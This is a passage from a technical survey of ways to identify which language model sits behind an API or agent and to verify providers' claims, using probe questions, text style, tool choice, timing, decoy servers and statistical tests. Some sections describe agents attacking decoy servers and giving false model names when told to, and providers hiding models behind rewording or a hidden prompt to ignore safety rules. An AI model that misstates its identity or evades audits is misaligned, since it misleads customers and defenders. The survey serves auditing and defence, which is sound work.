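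This version of LLMmap works only for a fixed list of models, and adding one means training the classifier again. A second version leaves out the final layer and uses the 384 numbers as a signature. In training, it receives pairs of reply sets. If both sets come from the same model under different settings, training pulls their signatures together, and if they come from different models, training pushes them apart. To identify an endpoint, LLMmap compares its signature a with each signature b in a database, using

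cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

This cosine similarity is 1 when two signatures point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The method returns the most similar entry in the database. To add a model, a user only has to send it the eight questions, preferably under several settings, and store the average signature.

### How accurate LLMmap was

| Task | Was the model in the classifier's training data? | Was it among the candidates? | Accuracy |
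|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from the fixed list of 42 | Yes | Yes | 95.3% |
| Find the nearest signature | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| Find the nearest signature, after leaving the model out of training | No | Yes | 81.2% |
| Find the nearest signature for ten newly added models | No | Yes | 81.7% |
| Decide whether a model is in the database at all | No | In half of the cases | 82.3% |

Random guessing among the 42 models would be right 2.4% of the time. The first three questions on the fixed list were enough for about 90% accuracy, and questions after the eighth added little. Accuracy was at least 90% for every model except Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored about 85% because it was confused with Smaug, a model fine-tuned from it.

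Pasquini and colleagues repeated the greedy search on 30 everyday tasks and on 30 questions that GPT-4o had written to identify models. The classifier's accuracy was respectable with both sets, though lower than with the original eight questions.

The signature version loses about four percentage points of accuracy on familiar models, but anyone can extend its database. The 81% figures are a more realistic guide to its performance in use, since most models that users want to add will have appeared after the classifier was trained. Five of the ten new models had relatives in the training data, and accuracy was almost the same with or without them. Relatives may have made the signatures slightly better, but they also gave LLMmap more similar entries to confuse.

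### Recognising that a model is not on the list

Pasquini and colleagues call the signature version "open-set" because it can handle models that were absent from training. In the first four tests in the table, however, the true model was always one of the candidates, so they are closed-set in the stricter sense. Only the last test checks whether LLMmap can detect that the true model is not among the candidates.

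Pasquini and colleagues trained a separate classifier to decide whether a model was listed, using six statistics of the distances to all entries, including the smallest distance, the average and the variance. Simply rejecting a match when the nearest signature was too far away proved unreliable, because typical distances vary from one model to another. On the ten new models, the classifier was right 82.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

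That may not be accurate enough when unlisted models are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 endpoints run an unlisted model, and that the classifier has the same error rate on listed and unlisted models. It will flag about 82 of the 100, but also about 159 of the other 900, so only about a third of the endpoints it flags will be running an unlisted model.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, use a different rule, similar to Nmap's refusal to name a system when two candidates score almost the same. They accept the best candidate only if

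(highest similarity) − (second-highest similarity) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the observer sets. Raising τ makes the accepted answers more reliable and rejects more unlisted models, but it also rejects more correct answers. The rule has a weakness when two close relatives are both on the list. They may score almost equally, and then the observer gets no answer even though the right one is there.

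### Altering the replies

A provider that knows LLMmap's questions can try to disguise its model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a defence that replaced any reply containing the name of the model or its developer, or a typical refusal phrase, before the user saw it. One version substituted a fixed sentence declining to answer, and another substituted a reply from a randomly chosen model. Both cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model's replies lowered it further because they provided evidence for the wrong model, rather than just removing evidence for the right one.

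The observer can get around this defence by choosing other questions. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the questions about identity and the harmful request with questions from the remaining families, accuracy returned to about its original level. Random sets of 30 everyday prompts are harder to block and still gave about 90% accuracy, but to use them the observer has to retrain the classifier on the replies and ask nearly four times as many questions.

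Rewording every reply is a stronger defence, because the provider doesn't have to recognise the questions. Kurian and colleagues had a second model rephrase the replies of nine small models. This reduced LLMmap's identification rate from 90–100% to 5–45%, depending on the model. With the best of seven instructions for rephrasing, LLMmap identified the original model in 24.4% of attempts and the rewording model in 17.2%.

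The reworded replies kept their meaning by one measure, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 between the embeddings of the original and reworded texts. But a wrong digit or a broken line of code might make a reply useless while hardly changing the similarity. The provider also has to run a second model to reword every answer. Kurian and colleagues tested LLMmap's existing classifier, so an observer who trained a new one on reworded replies might recover some of the lost accuracy.

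### Results on newer models

All 42 models in LLMmap's main test date from 2024 or earlier, and later evaluations differ on how well it still works. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold APIs, reports 96% accuracy in a controlled check, but that check involved confirming or rejecting a claimed model, which is easier than picking one from a long list.

Li, Zhang and Meng found much lower identification accuracy. They tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4, under 18 system prompts. With 27 candidates and reference signatures from a single general system prompt, LLMmap's top-ranked candidate was correct in 36.6% of cases. With references from many system prompts and only the 12 tested models as candidates, accuracy rose to 57.4%. The 57.4% figure is the fairer comparison with the 81% above, because LLMmap's database entries are meant to average over several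 settings.

The drop may have causes other than newer models. Ten of the 18 system prompts came from collections of prompts for real services and were on average more than eight times as long as the six taken from LLMmap's own set. Li, Zhang and Meng were also testing LLMmap as a competitor to their own method.

Many services now run guardrails, filters that block suspicious inputs, and these can block the questions used to identify a model. In tests, one filter flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions as prompt injections, and another flagged four as attempts to bypass safety rules. A third, which blocks questions unrelated to a service's purpose, rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and service.

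Li, Zhang and Meng's AdaptPrint sends each service a question that suits it, such as a software question for a programming assistant, instead of using fixed questions. It gives the first half of the service's reply to every candidate model and compares each candidate's continuation with the real second half. A long passage from the reply already reflects the hidden system prompt, so a candidate can produce a similar continuation without seeing that prompt. AdaptPrint also compares the candidates' direct answers and their answers to a follow-up question. With three starting questions, it identified the right model among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases, and the off-topic filter rejected only three of its 54 questions. However, the observer has to query every candidate again for each new service, which costs about four cents in total.

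Observers with direct access to an API can use much simpler questions. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks for single words, with questions such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". The profile of each model is a count of its answers, usually from eight repetitions of each question. For a set of new answers, the score of model m is

Σ log [ (nₘ(c, a) + 0.1) ÷ (Nₘ(c) + 0.1 V(c)) ].

The sum is over the new answers. Here nₘ(c, a) is the number of times model m gave answer a to question c in its profile, Nₘ(c) is the number of times Parikh asked m that question, and V(c) is the number of different answers to c across all the models, plus one. The prediction is the model with the highest score. The 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

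Suppose one model answered "petrichor" to "Name a smell" in six of eight repetitions, another never did, and V(c) is 20. The fraction is 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 for the first model and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 for the second, so one new answer of "petrichor" favours the first model by a factor of 61. Unusual answers provide most of the evidence because most models give the same common answers to most questions.

Among 94 models, five answers identified the right one 28.1% of the time, ten answers 54.5%, 20 answers 78.2% and 40 answers 92.5%, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Greedy search also improved accuracy here, with ten selected questions, asked twice each, identifying the model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when Parikh repeated the selection on a different half of the data, only four of the ten questions were chosen again, which suggests that many questions give similar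 information.

With the full set of questions, the profiles also identified all ten models on a different hosting service. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. So current models are still easy to tell apart when the observer can ask anything, even though LLMmap did poorly when models had long system prompts. But a medical chatbot that filters off-topic questions would probably refuse to name a poet.

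Yan and colleagues get more information from each question by offering a choice of answers and optimising the list of options. They first ask several models to suggest options for each question and keep the questions with the most varied suggestions. Another language model then removes options that all the models tend to choose. For example, when asked for a classic shape for a board-game token, each of the four models in one test chose "meeple", a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. Without that option, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the knight 19 times, Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose the thimble, Gemini-3.7-Flash chose the cone 19 times, and Kimi-K2.6 always chose the car.

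Yan and colleagues designed ten such questions for websites to identify the model behind a visiting agent. The questions identified 25 current models with 99.0% accuracy. The site presents them as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors, and the agent answers them to reach the page. In tests with seven models in four agents, 30 answers were enough for 99.7% accuracy.

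## Identifying a model from ordinary text, tool use and timing

People trying to identify a model can't always choose the questions it answers. A company that reviews the logs of its employees' AI tools, for example, sees only the answers to questions the employees asked. Ordinary answers can still identify a model, because models differ in how they write about almost any subject. Agents also leave evidence in the tools they choose and the requests they send, and the timing of an answer can help too.

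### Training a classifier on everyday answers

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same everyday prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of each model's answers and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was LLM2vec, an embedding model, with an extra layer that scores each candidate. It named the right model from a single answer 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

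Models from the same family were much harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions were the most alike, and a classifier trained on just those two was right 63.1% of the time.

The classifier also works on prompts unlike those in its training data. For four smaller open-weight models, accuracy was 96.3% on prompts from the training collection and 92.4% on a separate set of real users' conversations. Asking the models for at most 100 words lowered the 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Temperature had little effect on the text. A classifier trained to tell five temperatures of one model apart was right only 37.9% of the time, so an observer probably doesn't need to know the temperature to recognise the model.

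### Which cues identify the model

To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on the altered answers.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on the five models |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
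| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Most of the information that identifies a model is in its word choice. Accuracy stays close to 90% even after the words are shuffled, which removes their order but keeps how often each one appears. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall". Claude used "according to" and "based on" more than the other models did, and "the" and "and" less. The first token of an answer alone gave about 50% accuracy.

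Formatting is a weaker cue that largely duplicates the information in the words, so a provider that strips all formatting makes identification only slightly harder. GPT-4o tended to add headings and put key points in bold, while many of Claude's answers had neither.

A paraphrase changes many of the words, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what they say. For example, GPT-4o gave longer explanations with more background, while Claude kept to the main points. But a paraphrase or translation may also preserve an answer's length and the order of its points, so differences in meaning may not explain all of the remaining accuracy. A summary removes more of this structure, and accuracy drops much further.

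Sun and colleagues trained each new classifier on answers rewritten in the same way as the test answers, so these results don't show that an existing classifier can identify a model from paraphrased text. LLMmap's existing classifier did badly on Kurian and colleagues' reworded replies. To identify a model whose answers have been disguised, an observer probably needs examples of known models' answers disguised in the same way.

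The classifier also has no "none of these" option. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o. An observer whose list of candidates omitted Grok-2 would repeatedly get the same wrong name, and might well find that consistency convincing.

### Combining chosen and ordinary questions

In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) tested whether a model can be identified from ordinary answers when its system prompt is hidden. They simulated 1,000 applications, each running one of 14 models in a role such as gardening adviser, with varying temperatures and prompt templates. They trained a text classifier on the models' answers to 5,000 general prompts. It identified the right model 70.8% of the time from one answer and 79.4% from ten. LLMmap, which sends its own questions, reached 74.4% on the same applications.

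They then combined the two methods by taking a weighted average of the probabilities that each assigns to a model m:

P(m) = α P_chosen(m) + (1 − α) P_ordinary(m),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose that LLMmap gives model A a probability of 0.5 and model B 0.4, while the ordinary answers give A 0.2 and B 0.7. With α = 0.5, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.55, so the method picks B.

The combination of LLMmap and the text classifier was 86.5% accurate with ten inferences. With only one, it was 80.5% accurate, more than either method achieved alone with ten, so adding the second method helped more than adding inferences. The two methods did worse on different models. LLMmap recognised DeepSeek 74.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the text classifier, but LLMmap did better on Mixtral. Asking the model for its name gave the right answer only 31.6% of the time and did not improve the combination.

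When Bhardwaj and Mishra broke the results down by family, the combined method scored at least 91.8% for every family. Overall accuracy was lower, so most of the remaining errors were probably between versions in the same family, such as the three GPT models on the list. An observer who can send LLMmap's questions can usually send ordinary ones too, so combining them takes little extra effort, but someone who only has logs can't use the combined method.

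### Tool choice as a fingerprint

When a model uses a tool, it writes a structured call that names a function and supplies its inputs. Some services return only this call and discard the surrounding text, so a text classifier has nothing to classify. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the model by its choice of tool.

One of their tasks asks a model to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2 pm. The model can choose from four tools with identical descriptions but different names (create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event). Any of them would work, so the choice depends on the model's preference, much as it does when a model is asked to name an African animal. The tools are listed in random order so that position doesn't favor any of them.

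The full test has 20 such tasks. The auditor sends each one 50 times to the endpoint and 50 times to a trusted copy of the advertised model. If p(k, a) is the share of a system's 1,000 answers that consist of choice a on task k, the difference between the two systems is

T = Σ [p_ref(k, a) − p_end(k, a)]².

Suppose the trusted copy picks create_event 30 times and schedule_meeting 20 times, the endpoint picks them 10 and 40 times, and all other answers match. These two shares each differ by 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02, so T = 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008.

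Two samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. To measure how much, the auditor combines the two sets of answers to each task, splits them at random into two new sets, recomputes T, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the original T is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor reports a difference.

The tool-choice test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Two earlier tests that compare text also distinguished every pair, but the tool-choice test made fewer errors when the system prompt changed. Wang and colleagues gave five small models three different system prompts, ranging from a single space to about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The tool-choice test wrongly flagged 1 of the 15 cases as a different model, while the text tests flagged 10 and 8.

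Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in tool choice to training. When they replaced the tool names with random strings, the test still separated all 66 pairs in a smaller group of models, so familiarity with particular names can't fully explain the differences. Some of the signal may come from how often a model calls no tool or writes a malformed call, because the test counts both as choices.

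Several serving conditions caused problems:

- The customer-service prompt changed the format of Gemma-3-1B's tool calls, which produced the one false alarm above.
- Instructions from an agent framework, which asked for exactly one well-formed call, caused false alarms for two of six models.
- The test flagged a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B but accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B.
- It accepted an endpoint that sent half of its requests to GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o, and another that sent 60% to GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4.

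The last of these is the most serious for a customer, since a provider could save money on most requests and still pass. A provider that knows the tasks could also train a cheaper model to imitate the expected choices. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the imitation passed on the tasks used to train it but failed on new ones, so an auditor needs to keep some tasks secret.

### Telling the model from its harness

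An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions, runs its commands and returns the results. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that the same model may approach a task differently under different harnesses. Its method, LIDAR, uses three pairs of tasks to identify the model in a coding agent. They test how the agent checks its work, recovers from failures and handles a specification that conflicts with the tests. LIDAR requires that the observer be able to give the agent these tasks.

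A defender whose server is under attack can't do that and sees only the requests that arrive. The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth* ask visiting agents to name their model, but they also collect evidence that doesn't depend on an honest answer. One decoy releases credentials only after the agent writes something, such as a log entry of at least 80 characters. Pasquini and colleagues count the short character sequences in this writing, give rarer ones more weight, and compare the result with stored profiles of known models.

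They tested 15 models. Claude Opus 5 ran only in the Claude Code harness, and the other 14 ran in three others, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. The table gives the accuracy on two of the decoys. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Evidence | Tool server | Change-approval desk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, with familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Writing, with an unfamiliar type of task | 36% | 54% |
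| Writing, with an unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| The name the agent gave | 88% | 90% |
| Name if valid, otherwise writing | 90–91% | 92% |

When agents are free to give their real names, the writing adds only a few points. The writing also identifies some models much more reliably than others. Pooled over the decoys, it identified Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

An agent's writing becomes much more useful for identifying its model when the agent gives a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a fake name, the accuracy of identification from stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy from writing fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the test used fewer models and a single, familiar task.

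Pasquini and colleagues suggest trusting a stated name only if the database has a profile for that model. This rule raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%, but all three fake names in the test belonged to models without a profile. An attacker who gave the name of a model in the database would get past the rule.

The harness influences the writing less than the model does, so identifying it requires different evidence. Another decoy leaks three credentials in different formats. Hermes Agent shortens two of them before the model sees them, OpenClaw hides parts of a different pair, and OpenCode and Claude Code leave all three intact. If the agent later tries to log in with a shortened credential, the credential's form can reveal the harness. The decoy also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure when the harness gives up or moves on, and it checks whether several requests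 arrive at once.

These rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, only the harness could have produced the evidence, and the answer was always right in those runs. In most other runs, the model could have produced the same evidence. For example, a model that asks for one tool call at a time can look like a harness that runs calls one by one. Three of the failures were short sessions of four to six requests, which gave the defender too little evidence.

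Model and harness can therefore be separated fairly well. The writing classifier scored only three or four points lower on an unfamiliar harness, and the strongest harness evidence doesn't depend on the model. The exception is Claude Code, which ran only with Claude Opus 5, so a classifier that appears to recognise one may be recognising the other.

### Timing

Many services send each piece of an answer as soon as the model has generated it. If token i appears at time tᵢ, the inter-token time is

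Δtᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ.

The delay between tokens depends on the model's size and design, which determine how much computation each token takes. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) had six small models repeat the same text on the same processor. The models differed in their typical delay, in how much it fluctuated and in when it spiked.

The observer measures when data arrives, however, and not when the model generates it. If dᵢ is the time that token i spends in transit, the measured gap is

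Δtᵢ + (dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ).

A constant network delay doesn't change the gaps between tokens, so a model on a distant server is no harder to identify than one on a nearby server. A varying delay distorts the gaps, but an observer can average out some of this variation by taking more measurements. A service that puts several tokens in one packet also makes identification harder, because it hides the gaps between them.

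Hardware and server load affect timing even after measurements are averaged. A faster processor shortens every gap between tokens, and a busy server may lengthen them for hours. The same model can therefore have different timing at two honest providers, and two different models may have similar timing. This makes unexpected timing weak evidence that a provider has substituted another model.

Alhazbi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify 16 small models and 10 proprietary ones from timing and packet sizes. Its F1 score was 85% on a different day, 74% across different networks and 71% through a VPN. The F1 score combines how many of a model's answers the classifier finds with how often its attributions are right.

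Packet sizes can reveal more than timing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic from ten models that they ran themselves. Timing alone identified the model behind 66.5% of the answers. Features of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction, identified it for 94.2%. Bursts include timing as well as packet sizes, which depend partly on the words in the answer.

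They may also depend on the serving software. The size of the smallest burst hardly varied for a given model, but it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that how the software streams text, or extra data it attaches, could explain this. For instance, if every message contained the model's name, a longer name would make the message larger. A classifier that relied on burst size could fail when another provider served the same model.

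The traffic fingerprint also changed with the request. Adding instructions before and after each prompt cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and lowering the temperature to 0.3 cut it to 75.0%.

### What each method requires

An eavesdropper who can't read the traffic can observe only two of these signals, packet timing and size. They require more closely matched reference data than the others, because hardware, network and software all affect them. A customer with full access to an API can usually get better evidence from the answers.

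| Signal | What the observer has to see | Who chooses the input | What the observer needs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (Sun and colleagues) | The answers | Anyone | Ideally thousands of answers from each candidate |
| Chosen and ordinary questions (Bhardwaj and Mishra) | The answers | The observer, for at least some questions | Answers of both kinds from each candidate |
| Tool choice (Wang and colleagues) | Which tool the model calls | The observer | A trusted copy of the advertised model |
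| Behaviour on a decoy server (Pasquini and colleagues) | Requests that reach the server | The attacker, although the observer designs the server | Sample attacks by each model, and each harness's default behaviour |
| Packet timing and size (Alhazbi and colleagues; Pouryousef and colleagues) | When packets arrive and how large they are | Anyone | Recordings of each candidate under similar conditions |

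## Testing whether an API serves the model it claims

To verify a provider's claim, a customer can send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then use a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The tool-choice test described above is one example.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this kind of test to ordinary text. Let P(y | x) and Q(y | x) be the probabilities that the reference model and the endpoint give answer y to prompt x. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every answer and every prompt the auditor might send. The test measures how much the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's and computes a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis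 if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 0.05. With that threshold, an endpoint that serves the reference model fails at most 5% of the time.

Outside auditors had mostly compared scores on benchmarks with short answers, usually with the model set to give its most likely answer every time. This tests only the most likely answer, not the rest of the output distribution, and two models can get the same score while making different mistakes.

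### The maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It represents each answer y as a list of numbers φ(y), averages these lists for each model, and takes the squared distance between the two averages:

MMD = | E φ(y_P) − E φ(y_Q) |².

Here y_P is an answer from the reference model and y_Q is one from the endpoint. Write k(y, y′) for the product φ(y) · φ(y′), which is large when two answers are similar. Multiplying out the square gives

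MMD = E k(y_P, y′_P) + E k(y_Q, y′_Q) − 2 E k(y_P, y_Q).

Each of the first two terms is the average similarity of two answers from the same model, and the last is twice the average similarity of two answers from different models. If P and Q are identical, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The auditor only needs to compute the function k, called the kernel, and not φ.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the only possible answers are red, blue and green. The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

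| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Endpoint | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Two from the endpoint match with probability 0.34, and one from each with probability 0.32. The MMD is therefore 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.08. With this kernel, it equals the sum of the squared differences in the table, 0.2² + 0² + 0.2².

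An auditor has samples rather than true probabilities. Suppose ten answers from each side match the table exactly, so the reference model says red five times, blue three times and green twice. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, the two answers agree in 28 of the 90 pairs from the reference model, 24 of the 90 pairs from the endpoint and 32 of the 100 mixed pairs. The estimate is 28/90 + 24/90 − 2 × 32/100, or about −0.06. It is negative because answers agree slightly less within each sample than between the two. If the auditor pools the 20 answers and splits them at random, about 85% of splits give an estimate at least as high, so the test doesn't detect a difference. With 100 answers from each side in the same proportions, the estimate is 0.067, and fewer than 1% of random splits give one at least that high.

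### Comparing longer texts

Counting exact matches works for colours but not for paragraphs, because two samples of long answers may not contain a single repeated text. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ.

The Hamming kernel, named after a standard measure of the distance between strings, counts the positions where two answers have the same token. For example, "a red ball" and "a blue ball" match in two positions out of three. With this kernel, MMD compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "red cat" or "blue dog" equally often, and another answers "red dog" or "blue cat" equally often. They never give the same answer, yet their MMD is zero because each word is equally common at each position in both. Other kernels would detect any difference given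 enough answers, but they usually need more answers than the Hamming kernel.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts for up to 50 tokens each. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. Power varied greatly with the model. The test always detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B but detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it wrongly flagged the original. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

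Replacing the model altogether was easier to catch. The test had 100% power to detect any swap among 13 models, except for swaps within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for some pairs.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of Meta's model, since 16-bit precision is common and few customers would object to it.

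Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. These results describe the services in 2024, and providers have since replaced most of the models involved.

The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. This is weak evidence that Perplexity was serving another company's model, because a lower temperature could also explain the difference, and Gao and colleagues found differences in temperature easy to detect. Perplexity's answers were noticeably less varied than the reference answers, as they would be at a lower temperature, and several of its continuations of one prompt began with almost the same words.

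### Ranking the endpoint's answer among reference answers

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider might notice a customer who keeps repeating questions. Zhu, Ye and colleagues avoid repeating prompts in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They send each prompt to the endpoint once and generate 100 answers to it on a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor therefore needs the model's weights, which rules out proprietary models.

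The test scores each answer by how unusual it would be for the reference model. At each position, the auditor ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely according to the reference model and records the actual token's rank. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer that uses the most likely token at every position scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

The auditor then finds the place of the endpoint's score among the m reference scores. If the endpoint serves the same model under the same settings, all m + 1 answers are independent draws from one distribution. Nothing distinguishes the endpoint's answer from the others, so every ordering of the scores is equally likely, and

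P(the endpoint's score is in place j) = 1 ÷ (m + 1) for j = 1, …, m + 1.

The test breaks ties at random. With four reference answers, for example, an honest endpoint's score has a 20% chance of landing in each of the five places, so over 100 prompts it should land in each about 20 times. If an endpoint's score lands in the top place 40 times, the endpoint is returning unlikely tokens too often.

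To turn this into a p-value, Zhu and colleagues convert each place to a number r between 0 and 1, sort the n numbers from smallest to largest, and compute

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]².

The fractions (2i − 1)/(2n) are evenly spaced, so ω² is small when the places spread evenly and large when they bunch together. Evenly spread places show only that the two systems' scores have similar distributions, not that the models are the same, because two different models could in principle produce the same scores with different text.

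Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 queries to the endpoint. In each case, they varied the share of requests sent to the substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged the statistical power over that range. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| What the provider substituted | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
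| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B with a hidden prompt to ignore safety rules | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test did no better than random flagging on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. But it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data and outperformed the MMD test at every stage of that training. It also had the highest power when Zhu and colleagues replaced one of five open-weight models with another. The comparison slightly disadvantages the MMD test, which had only ten prompts with ten answers each, fewer than half as many answers as in Gao and colleagues' own simulations.

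### Verification from one-word answers

Both tests above use passages of text, but much shorter answers can be enough. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for answers such as a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. There were ten such tasks, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times, at an average cost of 21 cents per model. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57.

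Bruckner compares the answers p from a trusted copy with the answers q from the endpoint using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2,

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For the colour example it is about 0.04. The auditor averages it over all the questions and accepts the provider's claim if the average is below a threshold.

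A stricter threshold accepts fewer substitute models but wrongly rejects more endpoints that serve the model they claim. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections occur at the same rate. To estimate it, he split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with halves from other models.

| Questions | Queries, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
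|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 queries costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, so a customer could repeat it every day. But it has a 7.3% chance of rejecting an honest provider, which is too high to justify an accusation. The test may also perform worse against real substitutions, because most of Bruckner's comparisons were between unrelated models rather than closely related ones. Using a reference from a different provider makes the test less accurate.

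The method only works on models that answer directly. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning he couldn't turn off, because a hidden reasoning step may change the distribution of answers. For the same reason, he left out some endpoints that showed no reasoning but billed for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, apply a similar idea to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. They ask five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored reference answers per question. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question. The five values are then combined by computing

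T = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π,

where π is the usual constant, 3.14…. This formula gives small p-values much more influence than a plain average would. If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005, whereas the plain average is about 0.4. One revealing question can therefore be enough, even if the endpoint looks normal on the rest.

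Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. The average p-value was below 0.005 for every pair, including pairs from the same family, and around 0.5 to 0.6 when the API served the model it claimed. For the four advertised models whose costs they examined, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. These results are much better than Bruckner's, but they come from fewer models, with 50 answers per question instead of 15 and a much larger set of reference answers. They also cover only complete replacement by another of the 16 models, not quantisation.

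### What log-probabilities add

Log-probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In the earlier coin-flip example, telling a 50% chance of "heads" from a 51% chance takes tens of thousands of sampled answers, but an API that returns log-probabilities gives each probability directly.

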